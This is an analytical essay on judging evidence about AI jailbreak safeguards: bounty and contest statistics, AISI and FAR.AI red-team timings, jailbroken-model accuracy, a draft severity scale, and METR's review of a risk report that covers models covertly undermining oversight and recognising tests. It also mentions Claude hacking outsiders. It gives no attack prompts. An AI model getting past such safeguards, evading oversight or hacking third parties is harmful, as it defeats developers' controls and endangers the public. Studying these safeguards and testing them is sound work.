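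The figure of 339 also leaves out most of the 13,960 people who tried the contest, because Anthropic wanted to focus on those with some jailbreaking experience. At a rate of one success per 13,960 people, there would be a 99% chance that all 183 of the bounty's testers failed. The rate can also be measured in hours. The 339 participants spent about 3,700 hours and found one universal jailbreak, and Anthropic's central estimate for the bounty was 4,720 hours. At the contest's hourly rate, the bounty would have had a 28% chance of finding nothing. I think hours are the best measure, because a person who gives up after ten minutes hasn't tested much. But on any of the three counts, the bounty could easily have missed a universal jailbreak.

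With very few testers, the rule of three is too inaccurate and the exact formula is needed. Four private firms found no jailbreak of Astra that met OpenAI's criteria. If each firm counts as one try, the upper bound is 53%, so more than half of such firms might be able to succeed. A firm that works for weeks provides more evidence than one hobbyist, but the number of firms adds very little support to OpenAI's claim, and details of what they tried would add much more.

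A test that uses many attacks can also mislead. In July 2026 the research organisation FAR.AI tested four leading models under identical conditions (*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, 2026). According to The Cognitive Revolution's *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, the researchers used roughly 1,500 attacks, and Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood them all. By the rule of three, the 95% upper bound on the success rate of such attacks is about 0.2%. Yet OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports that the UK's AI Security Institute had found universal jailbreaks of GPT-5.6 Sol in every round of its own testing.

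These results are compatible. FAR.AI built its attacks mostly by combining publicly available techniques, so the attacks had much in common, and the 0.2% applies only to more attacks of that kind. The institute's experts could see OpenAI's internal policies and the reasoning of the system that monitors the model. OpenAI had also worked to fix the specific jailbreaks they reported before the launch. FAR.AI summarizes its own result more carefully than a success rate would, reporting that it found no universal jailbreak below an estimated cost of $14,000, whereas *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* puts the cost of breaking Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro at under $300 each.

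A null result also depends on what the testers were looking for. Anthropic reported that it had "not found evidence of a critical severity jailbreak" for Fable 5.1. "Critical" is the top band of the company's draft severity scale. If the word has the same meaning here, the statement could be true even if the model had many jailbreaks in the lower bands.

### What a release-day break proves

A published break seems much more conclusive than a failure, and for an absolute claim it is. It refutes "nobody can break this model". Most readers want to know something else, which is whether the safeguards are weak or strong compared with those of other models. For that, what matters is how much likelier the break was if the safeguards were weak. Bayes' rule says to multiply the odds by this ratio:

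odds after = odds before × (chance of the result if weak ÷ chance of the result if strong)

Suppose a reader thinks a new model is equally likely to be weak or strong. The probability that somebody posts a jailbreak on release day is 0.99 if the model is weak and 0.9 if it is strong. These two probabilities are invented, but both should be high because release-day jailbreaks are so routine. Their ratio is 1.1, so a post raises the reader's probability that the model is weak only from 50% to 52%.

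Suppose a team commits in advance to a 40-hour test that succeeds with probability 0.8 against a weak model and 0.05 against a strong one. A success is 16 times as likely if the model is weak, so it raises the reader's estimate that the model is weak from 50% to 94%. A failure lowers that estimate from 50% to 17%.

The strong model so often gets a jailbreak post on release day because many people try and only those who succeed post. If 100 hobbyists each have a 2.3% chance of breaking it, at least one of them succeeds 90% of the time. A release day without a jailbreak would be uncommon, but it would be better evidence than one with a jailbreak, because it would lower the chance that the model is weak to 9%.

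A post can be stronger evidence if it shows something difficult. Suppose a working jailbreak of a model's biology safeguards appears on release day for half of weak models and 5% of strong ones. A genuine jailbreak would then raise a reader's probability that the model is weak from 50% to 91%. But readers would need some way to check that the jailbreak was genuine, and a screenshot of a methamphetamine recipe doesn't provide one.

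Setting the 40-hour limit in advance is essential because a team that keeps going until it succeeds will eventually break the strong model too, and its success then provides as little evidence as the hobbyist's post.

### What gets lost before publication

The calculations above hold only if readers know about every test, which they don't. If 40 teams test a model and only the four that succeed publish, readers see four successes and no failures. Some of the other 36 may have learned more about the safeguards than the four did, but they had little reason to publish.

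How safe a model looks also depends on the topic tested. Xander Davies, who leads the AI Security Institute's red team, complained in a talk that jailbreaking is hard to follow from outside because system cards, academic papers and social media give conflicting impressions. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025) gives an example that explains much of the conflict. His team took about five hours to break one model on biological misuse and about ten minutes on other harmful subjects. The developer could truthfully report strong safeguards on the same day that somebody posted a toxic answer from the model. Readers will probably remember the toxic answer, or an answer about a weapon if there is one, even if most of the tests covered something else.

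Testers often have good reasons to withhold their prompts, but this prevents anyone else from measuring how often those prompts work. Some reports also omit the model's name. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), another New York Times reprint, describes how the institute's team used thousands of automated prompts to get one system to give a recipe for a lethal mixture. The newspaper agreed not to name the system. That was probably sensible, but readers learn only that at least one AI system has this weakness, which they could have assumed.

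Test results can go out of date when a developer changes its model or safeguards. *GPT-5.5 Matches Claude Mythos On 32-Step Cyberattack, UK AISI Reports* says that after the institute reported a universal jailbreak of GPT-5.5, a configuration problem kept it from verifying OpenAI's fix. The public therefore has good evidence that the jailbreak worked, but only OpenAI's word that it was fixed. Failed attempts can also become outdated, since a developer that loosens its classifiers to please customers may allow a jailbreak that 183 people had failed to find.

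Some findings never reach anyone who could use them. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* argues that outside researchers need effective channels for reporting jailbreaks. One of its authors, who found universal jailbreaks in two of four leading models, is writing from experience but would also benefit from better channels.

Hobbyists and newsrooms mostly leave out their failed attempts, which makes safeguards look weaker, but confidentiality agreements in bounty programs can have the opposite effect by hiding successful ones. I would guess that the public record exaggerates how easy it is to get a dangerous answer about biology and includes too little about how the best private attackers are doing, but nobody outside the companies can check.

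### From ten minutes to seven hours

The AI Security Institute has broken every system it has tested, so another success by its team is little evidence that a model is weak. Its timings are more informative, particularly the rise from ten minutes to more than seven hours between two models released six months apart. The two jailbreaks worked about equally well, and the institute expects a novice would need far longer than its expert did.

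The UK government announced the rise as "a roughly 40-fold improvement" between model generations. The arithmetic is right, but it compares only two models, with one time for each. The institute doesn't name the models or say whether the same company made both. Davies says the latest models from different developers took his team from about 30 minutes to about five hours, so some of the 40-fold gap may be a difference between companies rather than progress over time.

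Luck also affects how long it takes to find a jailbreak. Suppose the chance of finding one in the next minute is the same however long testers have already searched. Two equally hard models would then produce a gap this large in this direction only about 2% of the time, so the second model probably was harder. But the 95% range for the true ratio would run from about 1 to about 1,600. The need for a new method, when a public one had worked before, is better evidence of progress than the 40-fold difference in time. Davies calls time "a pretty rough metric" and says his team is working on better ones.

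The institute's newest published results concern hacking. In spring 2026 its experts developed a universal jailbreak of GPT-5.5 in about six hours. Digital Watch reports that it also worked on tasks that take the model many steps. The team tested GPT-5.6 before its July launch and found universal jailbreaks in every round, often within hours. The institute told OpenAI to expect more universal jailbreaks.

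These times aren't directly comparable, so they don't show that progress stopped at seven hours. The seven-hour figure is for biology, while the later ones are for hacking. The testers of GPT-5.6 also got live feedback on how its classifiers had labelled their requests, which ordinary attackers don't get and which presumably saved them a lot of time. Davies says his team develops more sophisticated attacks whenever defenders make progress, so a constant time of six hours could mean that safeguards and attacks are both improving. Testers could measure the change in safeguards separately by running last year's attacks against this year's model, as OpenAI does with the jailbreaks it already knows about.

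An old result is also weak evidence about a developer's next model. Davies attributes the gains mainly to companies' investment in safeguards rather than to smarter models. In data from the institute's competition with Gray Swan, differences in general ability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in models' resistance to attacks. A company that spends less on safeguards next year could easily release a smarter model that is easier to break.

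### How good is a jailbroken answer?

The institute warns beside its own timings that a model's compliance may not indicate risk, because it doesn't show whether the information is accurate or whether a novice could use it. The biotechnology researcher who read NBC News's ten answers had much the same objection. *The Jailbreak Tax*, a paper from April 2025, offers a way to measure part of the problem. *The Jailbreak Tax* (2025) separates getting an answer from getting a correct one, and defines the tax as the share of accuracy that the jailbreak destroys:

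tax = (accuracy without safeguards − accuracy when jailbroken) ÷ accuracy without safeguards

Accuracy when jailbroken is measured only on questions where the jailbreak succeeded, so refusals don't affect it. A model that gets 80% of questions right without safeguards and 60% when jailbroken has lost a quarter of its accuracy, a tax of 25%. The researchers used questions with known answers, including school mathematics that they had told the model to refuse, so they could grade the answers easily without judging whether a recipe for a weapon would work.

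The best recent measurements come from Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*. They applied 28 jailbreaks, most of them from experienced red-teamers, to five Claude models and tested the models on multiple-choice science questions. They tried ten ways of asking each question and kept the best score for each jailbreak, as a determined attacker might. The small model Haiku 4.5 lost 33.1% of its accuracy on average, so many of its jailbroken answers were worse than they looked. Opus 4.6, a much stronger model working at maximum effort, lost only 7.7%. Many of the jailbreaks disguised the question, and the stronger models were better at working it out.

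The average is also a poor guide to the attacks that matter most. The strongest jailbreak in the study reduced Opus 4.6's accuracy by about 2%. On 25 harmful biology prompts, it got past Anthropic's classifiers between 92% and 100% of the time, depending on the model. Zhu and colleagues conclude that developers shouldn't count on jailbreaks making a leading model much less capable. The opposite result would have been more convenient for Anthropic, where all four researchers work.

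A small loss of accuracy can still matter when a task has many steps. Suppose a plan needs ten correct answers in a row and the attacker can't spot mistakes. A model that is right 90% of the time gets all ten right 35% of the time. A 7.7% loss lowers its accuracy to about 83% and its chance of getting all ten right to 16%. Consistent with this, Zhu and colleagues found that jailbreaks damaged reasoning more than recall. In a preliminary test on a longer task, some of the jailbreaks cut performance by 40% on average.

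OpenAI's test of its best universal jailbreak of GPT-5.6 Sol is less reassuring about long tasks. OpenAI found the jailbreak during an automated search that took more than 700,000 GPU-hours, and tried it on a set of hacking tasks that can take hundreds of steps. With blocking switched off, the model completed 83.0% of the tasks with the jailbreak and 83.6% without it, so the jailbreak barely reduced the model's skill. With the safeguards on, the jailbroken model's success rate was 10.0%, which fell to 0% after OpenAI added further protections. A headline could accurately report any of these results, but they measure different things. The 83.0% is what an attacker would achieve if nothing blocked the request, the 10.0% is what the safeguards originally let through, and the 0% measures how well OpenAI fixed this particular attack.

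A model's answer can be accurate without providing uplift, because the same information may be on the first page of search results. Anthropic's draft severity scale illustrates this with Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that got a model to find the flaw that month, before any other tool could, would have been rated severe. The same answer today would go in the lowest band, because every scanner detects the flaw.

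The AI Security Institute has measured uplift directly by having non-experts write laboratory instructions for recovering a virus, some with leading AI models and some with only the internet. The odds of writing a feasible set of instructions were 4.7 times higher with AI, with a confidence interval from 2.8 to 7.9. If 10% of the internet group had succeeded, those odds would mean that about 34% of the AI group had, not the 47% that a success rate 4.7 times higher would give.

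This is far better evidence of danger than a screenshot, although writing feasible instructions is still easier than carrying them out. But the experiment only measured how much the models help. To measure the effect of a jailbreak, the institute would need to compare people using a guarded model with people using the same model jailbroken, and keep the internet group as a baseline.

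## Whether calibrated claims would produce better evidence

Many arguments about jailbreaks start because the developer never said which result would count against its claim. A developer making a calibrated claim specifies that result in advance. The term comes from forecasting, where forecasters are calibrated if it rains on about 70% of the days when they give a 70% chance of rain. Developers release too few models for anyone to check their safety claims that way, so calibrating a single claim means matching the strength of its wording to the strength of the evidence.

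### What a calibrated claim contains

In a calibrated claim, the developer names the harm that the safeguards should prevent and the attacker they should stop, since safeguards that stop a bored teenager may not stop a state hacking team. The developer also reports how much effort testers spent looking for flaws, what they found, and how uncertain that result is. Finally, the developer lists known failures and describes what finding would prove the claim wrong.

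Anthropic's statement that it launched Fable 5 with "the strongest safeguards we've ever applied to a model" includes none of this. Most of the missing information was public, but scattered across several posts. Put together, it might read:

> Fable 5's safeguards are meant to stop people with ordinary accounts from using it to find software flaws that other public models miss, or to write code that exploits flaws. Before launch, outside testers spent over 1,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak and found none. Similar testers might still find one every 330 hours. The UK's AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a brief test. We expect people to find narrow jailbreaks. We are wrong if anyone finds, in under 100 hours, a method that gets Fable 5 to report half of the flaws that Mythos 5 finds and Opus 4.8 misses.

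The thresholds in the last sentence are invented, and Anthropic would have to choose its own. The 330 hours come from applying the rule of three to hours instead of people. If testers find nothing in 1,000 hours, the 95% upper bound is about three finds per 1,000 hours, or one per 330 hours. That bound holds only for similar testers working at a steady rate. The institute broke GPT-5.5 in about six hours, so it is clearly not a similar tester.

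Anthropic supplied the first part of such a claim in mid-2026, when it published a list of what Fable 5's cybersecurity classifiers should block, sorted into four categories. The classifiers should block everything in the two most dangerous categories, which include ransomware, sabotage of power or water systems, and exploit development. They also block much of the third, which includes finding flaws that other tools can already find. They should allow the fourth, which includes debugging and fixing known flaws, so any blocks there are probably mistakes. A tester who has read the list knows that getting Fable 5 to debug a program doesn't refute Anthropic's claim about the classifiers.

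Known failures are probably the hardest part for a company to publish. Anthropic published one in August 2026, a gap in one of its classifiers that it hadn't noticed for eleven months. According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the company also retroactively revised one of its chemical and biological risk ratings because of the gap.

### Where testers would aim

The incentive model can show how admitting a weakness might change what testers look for. Suppose a developer simply calls its model safe. A tester has a 90% chance of finding a narrow jailbreak, which would earn attention worth 20. The search takes effort worth 1, so the expected return is 0.9 × 20 − 1 = 17. A universal jailbreak would earn attention worth 60, but the tester has only a 10% chance of finding one and the search takes effort worth 4. The expected return is then 0.1 × 60 − 4 = 2, so the tester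 looks for the narrow jailbreak instead.

Now suppose the developer says at launch that it expects people to find narrow jailbreaks. Finding one no longer contradicts the company, so the attention it gets might fall to 2, and the return to 0.9 × 2 − 1 = 0.8. Looking for a universal jailbreak now has the higher return, and a universal jailbreak is also the result that the developer and its customers most need to know about.

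Stated limits would also make results easier to compare. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak of Fable 5 below an estimated $14,000, so the next tester can try to find a cheaper one. If every developer published the cost of the cheapest universal jailbreak it knew of, who found it and what access they had, customers could compare models without relying on vague descriptions of their safety.

A narrow finding would also be less alarming. Officials who knew a developer expected several narrow jailbreaks would have less reason to take the first one as a sign that all the safeguards were failing. They might still worry, as they did in June 2026, but the developer could point to a limit it had set before the argument began.

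### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

The closest real example is Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026), a 186-page assessment of whether the company's models could cause a catastrophe. Its section on misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developer didn't intend, divides the argument into eight numbered claims. The first is that models are "unlikely to have strong covert capabilities", meaning that they probably couldn't secretly undermine the company's oversight. Anthropic also lists ways it could be wrong. For example, models may recognise tests more often than it believes.

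On 20 October METR, a nonprofit that evaluates leading AI models, published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers accepted as their best guess that the risk was low as of July, but rejected much of the report's support for this conclusion. They thought the risk was low mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

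A safety claim that explains why the risk is low is much more useful than a verdict of "safe" or "unsafe", because it suggests how long the conclusion will hold. If the risk is low mostly because current models aren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe, developers need a new argument for a more capable model, even if nothing has gone wrong by then.

Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and described their review as relatively lightweight, but examples Anthropic had left out of the public version led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. A reader of the public version couldn't have reached that conclusion, however clearly Anthropic numbered its claims. Anthropic also had the right to redact or veto the review. It redacted nothing, and Jurkovic and colleagues say its feedback didn't change their conclusions,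 but the public might never have heard of a review the company vetoed.

In the previous risk report, Anthropic had used a survey about internal use of its models as evidence that they couldn't automate research and development. METR (2026) found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a negative one, and also criticised the small sample and the wording of the questions. METR accepted the conclusion that the risk was very low because of other evidence, including its own tests of the model, but said it would probably have rejected that conclusion if the report had been the only evidence. Anthropic then gave METR a revised version. Reviewers can find an error like the miscounted answer only if the company shows its working, and a claim like "the strongest safeguards we've ever applied" includes none.

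A precise claim can still be poorly calibrated. In August Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2", the company's threshold for an early warning. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, a consultant's commentary (Brinsa, 2026), reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below two, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low. According to the commentary, Anthropic also acknowledged there that the overall speed-up might be above two, but the public version left out this uncertainty.

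METR noticed the difference because it had far more access this time. Between 12 August and 29 October, it saw internal training data and benchmark scores for unreleased models, and it interviewed researchers. It used one of Anthropic's indicators to calculate that progress had accelerated by a factor of 1.97. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risk had been low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold.

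Readers can't check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers move faster. METR was at least free to say where redactions affected its conclusions. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that the company began giving a METR team "employee-like access" in October. It also says that evaluators need expertise and independence, and shouldn't hold shares in the company they evaluate.

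These reviews are good evidence that explicit claims lead to specific criticism, but weak evidence that such claims attract testers, because Anthropic arranged the access itself. A company willing to write 186 pages about its own risks is probably also more willing than most to give reviewers access. Nobody knows what METR would have found at a company that made only vague safety claims.

### A severity scale for jailbreaks

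Calibrated claims also need a shared way to describe the results that might refute them. Anthropic is attempting to provide one with its draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale, which it is developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The scale's five levels run from CJS-0, for jailbreaks of no severity, to CJS-4, for critical ones. Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below.

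The score depends on four things:

- **Capability gain** is the scale's term for uplift, meaning how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, including weaker AI models. The top score of 4 requires expert-level output, or major help to experts, with severe consequences if misused.
- **Breadth** measures how many targets or kinds of attack the method works on. A method that works on only one vulnerability scores zero.
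- **Ease of weaponization** measures how little effort and skill it takes to turn a known method into a working attack.
- **Discoverability** measures how easily an attacker could get hold of the method. A public method gets full marks, while one that took months of specialist work, or that a trusted person keeps confidential, gets zero.

The scorer starts with capability gain. If it is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak is CJS-0. Otherwise the scorer adds up the four scores and converts the sum into a level. The scorer can then raise this level, for instance if the developer has no quick fix, but can't lower it.

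If Anthropic's account is right, Amazon's report on Fable 5 rates CJS-0 because weaker models could produce the same answers. That makes the capability gain zero, so the other three scores don't affect the rating.

A critic would dispute that zero, because Anthropic's comparison covered only the answers in Amazon's report, not everything the same request could get from Fable 5. If the request could also get flaws that only a Mythos-class model can find, capability gain would be above zero. The other scores would then count, and some might be high. The method found several vulnerabilities, so breadth would probably not be zero, and it used ordinary requests to repair code, which take little skill to write. A small disagreement about capability gain could therefore change the final level a lot.

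Anthropic puts exploit development in a category that Fable 5 should block, but the exploit demonstration in Amazon's report rates only CJS-0 on this scale because weaker models can write the exploit too. The two judgements are consistent, because one is about what the safeguard should stop and the other is about what an attacker gains. But a company could accurately announce that a jailbreak was CJS-0 without disclosing that a safeguard had failed at something it was built to do. Developers should report both the rating and the safeguard failure.

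Comparing jailbreaks with existing tools also makes a developer's score depend on its rivals. If another company releases an equally capable model with weaker safeguards, jailbreaks of Fable 5 get a lower severity rating even if Anthropic has improved nothing. This is reasonable for measuring danger, since attackers will use whatever is easiest, but it makes the scale a poor measure of a company's safeguards.

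So far the developer is scoring itself. Anthropic proposes to use the scale to decide how quickly it responds to new jailbreaks, and no company is a neutral judge of whether a flaw in its own product matters. The rule against lowering scores helps less than it seems to, because scoring can stop at the first question. The draft also doesn't make clear whether someone can raise a score that has stopped at zero. Amazon is helping to develop the scale and could score its own report. A government institute or an outside evaluator could also score it, and publishing the scores side by side would show where the scorers disagree. Anthropic calls the scale an early draft and has asked for criticism.

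### Objections to calibrated claims

Journalists often report hedged claims as plain ones, so careful wording may make little difference. Anthropic admitted at Fable 5's launch that universal jailbreaks might exist, but people still treated a narrow one as a broken promise. Most of the METR team thought Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but they wouldn't have been surprised by a factor of 1.3 or 3. The summary of ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) says simply that Anthropic is developing its AI systems "twice as quickly as last year".

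Developers can make it more likely that a qualification gets reported by putting it in the sentence they expect journalists to quote. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* correctly applies the "over 99%" figure for the new classifier only to the jailbreak Amazon found, as Anthropic's post does. The article also mentions that some requests are wrongly blocked. But it leaves out Anthropic's admission, elsewhere in the post, that full robustness is probably impossible. It also attributes the words "extraordinarily strong" to the US government's researchers, although Anthropic wrote only that they agreed with this description. One article is little evidence, but it suggests that reporters keep the caveats that are hardest to cut.

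Modest claims may also draw less free testing. In the example above, the tester's best return fell from 17 to 2 when the developer admitted to narrow jailbreaks, so anyone with another project worth 5 would stop testing the model. The developer could win them back by paying 50 for a universal jailbreak, which would raise the expected return to 0.1 × (60 + 50) − 4 = 7. This would cost the company money, but it would be paying for the evidence it needs. The free testing that a boast attracts may not be worth much. Oracle's boast, for example, drew attackers who were looking for holes in the wrong operating system.

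Stating limits precisely might also help attackers. A developer can reduce this risk by describing limits in terms of harm, hours and results, leaving out the methods, and waiting to describe a known weakness until it has fixed it. Some risk remains, because criminals can use FAR.AI's published costs of under $300 for breaking some models to decide where to start, just as customers can use them to decide what to avoid. Commercial secrecy is a separate reason for vagueness, and the public should be more sceptical of it. Anthropic said it redacted METR's evidence because of competition between developers. Giving an outside reader full access is only a partial substitute for publishing.

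The hardest objection to answer is that testers may ignore whatever a developer doesn't claim. A company could make an excellent claim about cyberattacks and say nothing about how its chatbot talks to lonely teenagers. Researchers who follow Rando's advice to attack stated defences would have less reason to test those conversations. Tests that run on every major model, such as CNN's and Gray Swan's, cover part of the gap. Developers could also agree on a fixed list of harms and write "no claim" where they have no evidence, which would at least make the omissions easy to find.

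### Do developers have a reason to be precise?

California's SB 53, a law covering the most powerful AI models, gives developers one reason to keep evidence for their safety claims. It forbids them to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or about how they manage it, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. The law exempts statements made in good faith that were reasonable under the circumstances. A developer that kept a log of its tests could show that its statements met this standard much more easily than one that had only described its model in flattering terms.

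But the law defines a catastrophe as, roughly, an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage. A promise that a teddy bear is safe for children falls well outside that definition. It falls under consumer protection law, which several states are now using against OpenAI. Florida sued the company in June 2026, and eight more state attorneys general sued it on 14 October, according to Tech Policy Press's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026). The states allege that OpenAI presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not. OpenAI responded that it had built "industry-leading age-specific protections", which is another comparative claim.

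Companies could respond to these laws by saying less. American courts tend to dismiss vague boasts as sales talk and to treat specific figures as statements of fact, so a cautious lawyer might prefer "our strongest safeguards yet" to checkable numbers. If the states win, calling a chatbot safe will become risky too, and companies will presumably be more likely to drop the word than to publish refusal rates for conversations with teenagers.

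SB 53 makes it harder for developers to stay silent about catastrophic risk. When the largest developers release a new model, they must publish summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments and the results, and say how far outside evaluators were involved. They may redact trade secrets, but must describe and justify the redactions as far as they can. The law imposes no such duty for everyday harms. Developers will probably become more precise about risks such as bioweapons, but say less about other risks or add longer disclaimers.

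Anthropic's position on these laws is mixed. In a reply reproduced in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026), its chief executive Dario Amodei says the company argued for a stronger version of SB 53 than California passed. But Anthropic has given Congress a draft bill that would override significant parts of state law, which could weaken the legal reasons to be accurate. The company has also filed to sell shares to the public, so it could be liable to investors for false statements in that filing. Companies usually protect themselves from this liability with long lists of generic risks, and Mowshowitz's first comment on Anthropic's filing was that it "repeats a lot."

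Critics can sometimes get a developer to correct a claim without going to court. Anthropic wrote to Congress that a misconfiguration best explained incidents in which Claude had hacked outsiders, and later walked the letter back. According to Mowshowitz, Amodei accepted that the company could have handled this better.

### An experiment with the wording

An experiment could test whether calibrated claims improve the evidence. An independent organiser would run a bounty on one guarded model and randomly give each tester one of three descriptions of it: a boast that these are the developer's strongest safeguards yet, a bare statement that nobody has found a universal jailbreak, or a full calibrated claim. All three would have to be true, so that the organiser deceived nobody. Testers would get the same access, pay and deadline, and would log their hours and failures.

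Universal jailbreaks are too rare for their number to be a good measure of success. At the rate of Anthropic's public contest, a group of 290 people would find about one. The organiser could instead measure the share of testers who spend most of their time on the limit that matters. If that share were 20% after the boast and 30% after the calibrated claim, the study would need about 290 testers in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The total would be nearly 900 people, compared with 183 active testers in Anthropic's first classifier bounty and 339 participants in its public contest.

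A second part would test whether modest claims discourage people from testing a model. Unpaid testers would choose among several models, with the descriptions randomly reassigned for each person, and the organiser would count the hours people spent testing models under each description. The organiser would also publish the best results under the testers' names, since otherwise testers could expect little attention for their work.

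In the third part, which would need no jailbreakers, journalists, officials and ordinary readers would each see the same successful attack alongside one of the three descriptions, and estimate how often the attack would work if repeated. The organiser would already have measured the true rate, so it could tell which description led to the most accurate estimates.

Testers might discover online that they had read different descriptions. A contest also can't reproduce the publicity of a real launch, so the second part would probably understate how much unpaid testing a boast attracts. Still, if testers who read the full version worked far fewer hours without choosing better targets, and readers' estimates were no more accurate, developers would have little reason to replace their slogans with longer, calibrated statements.
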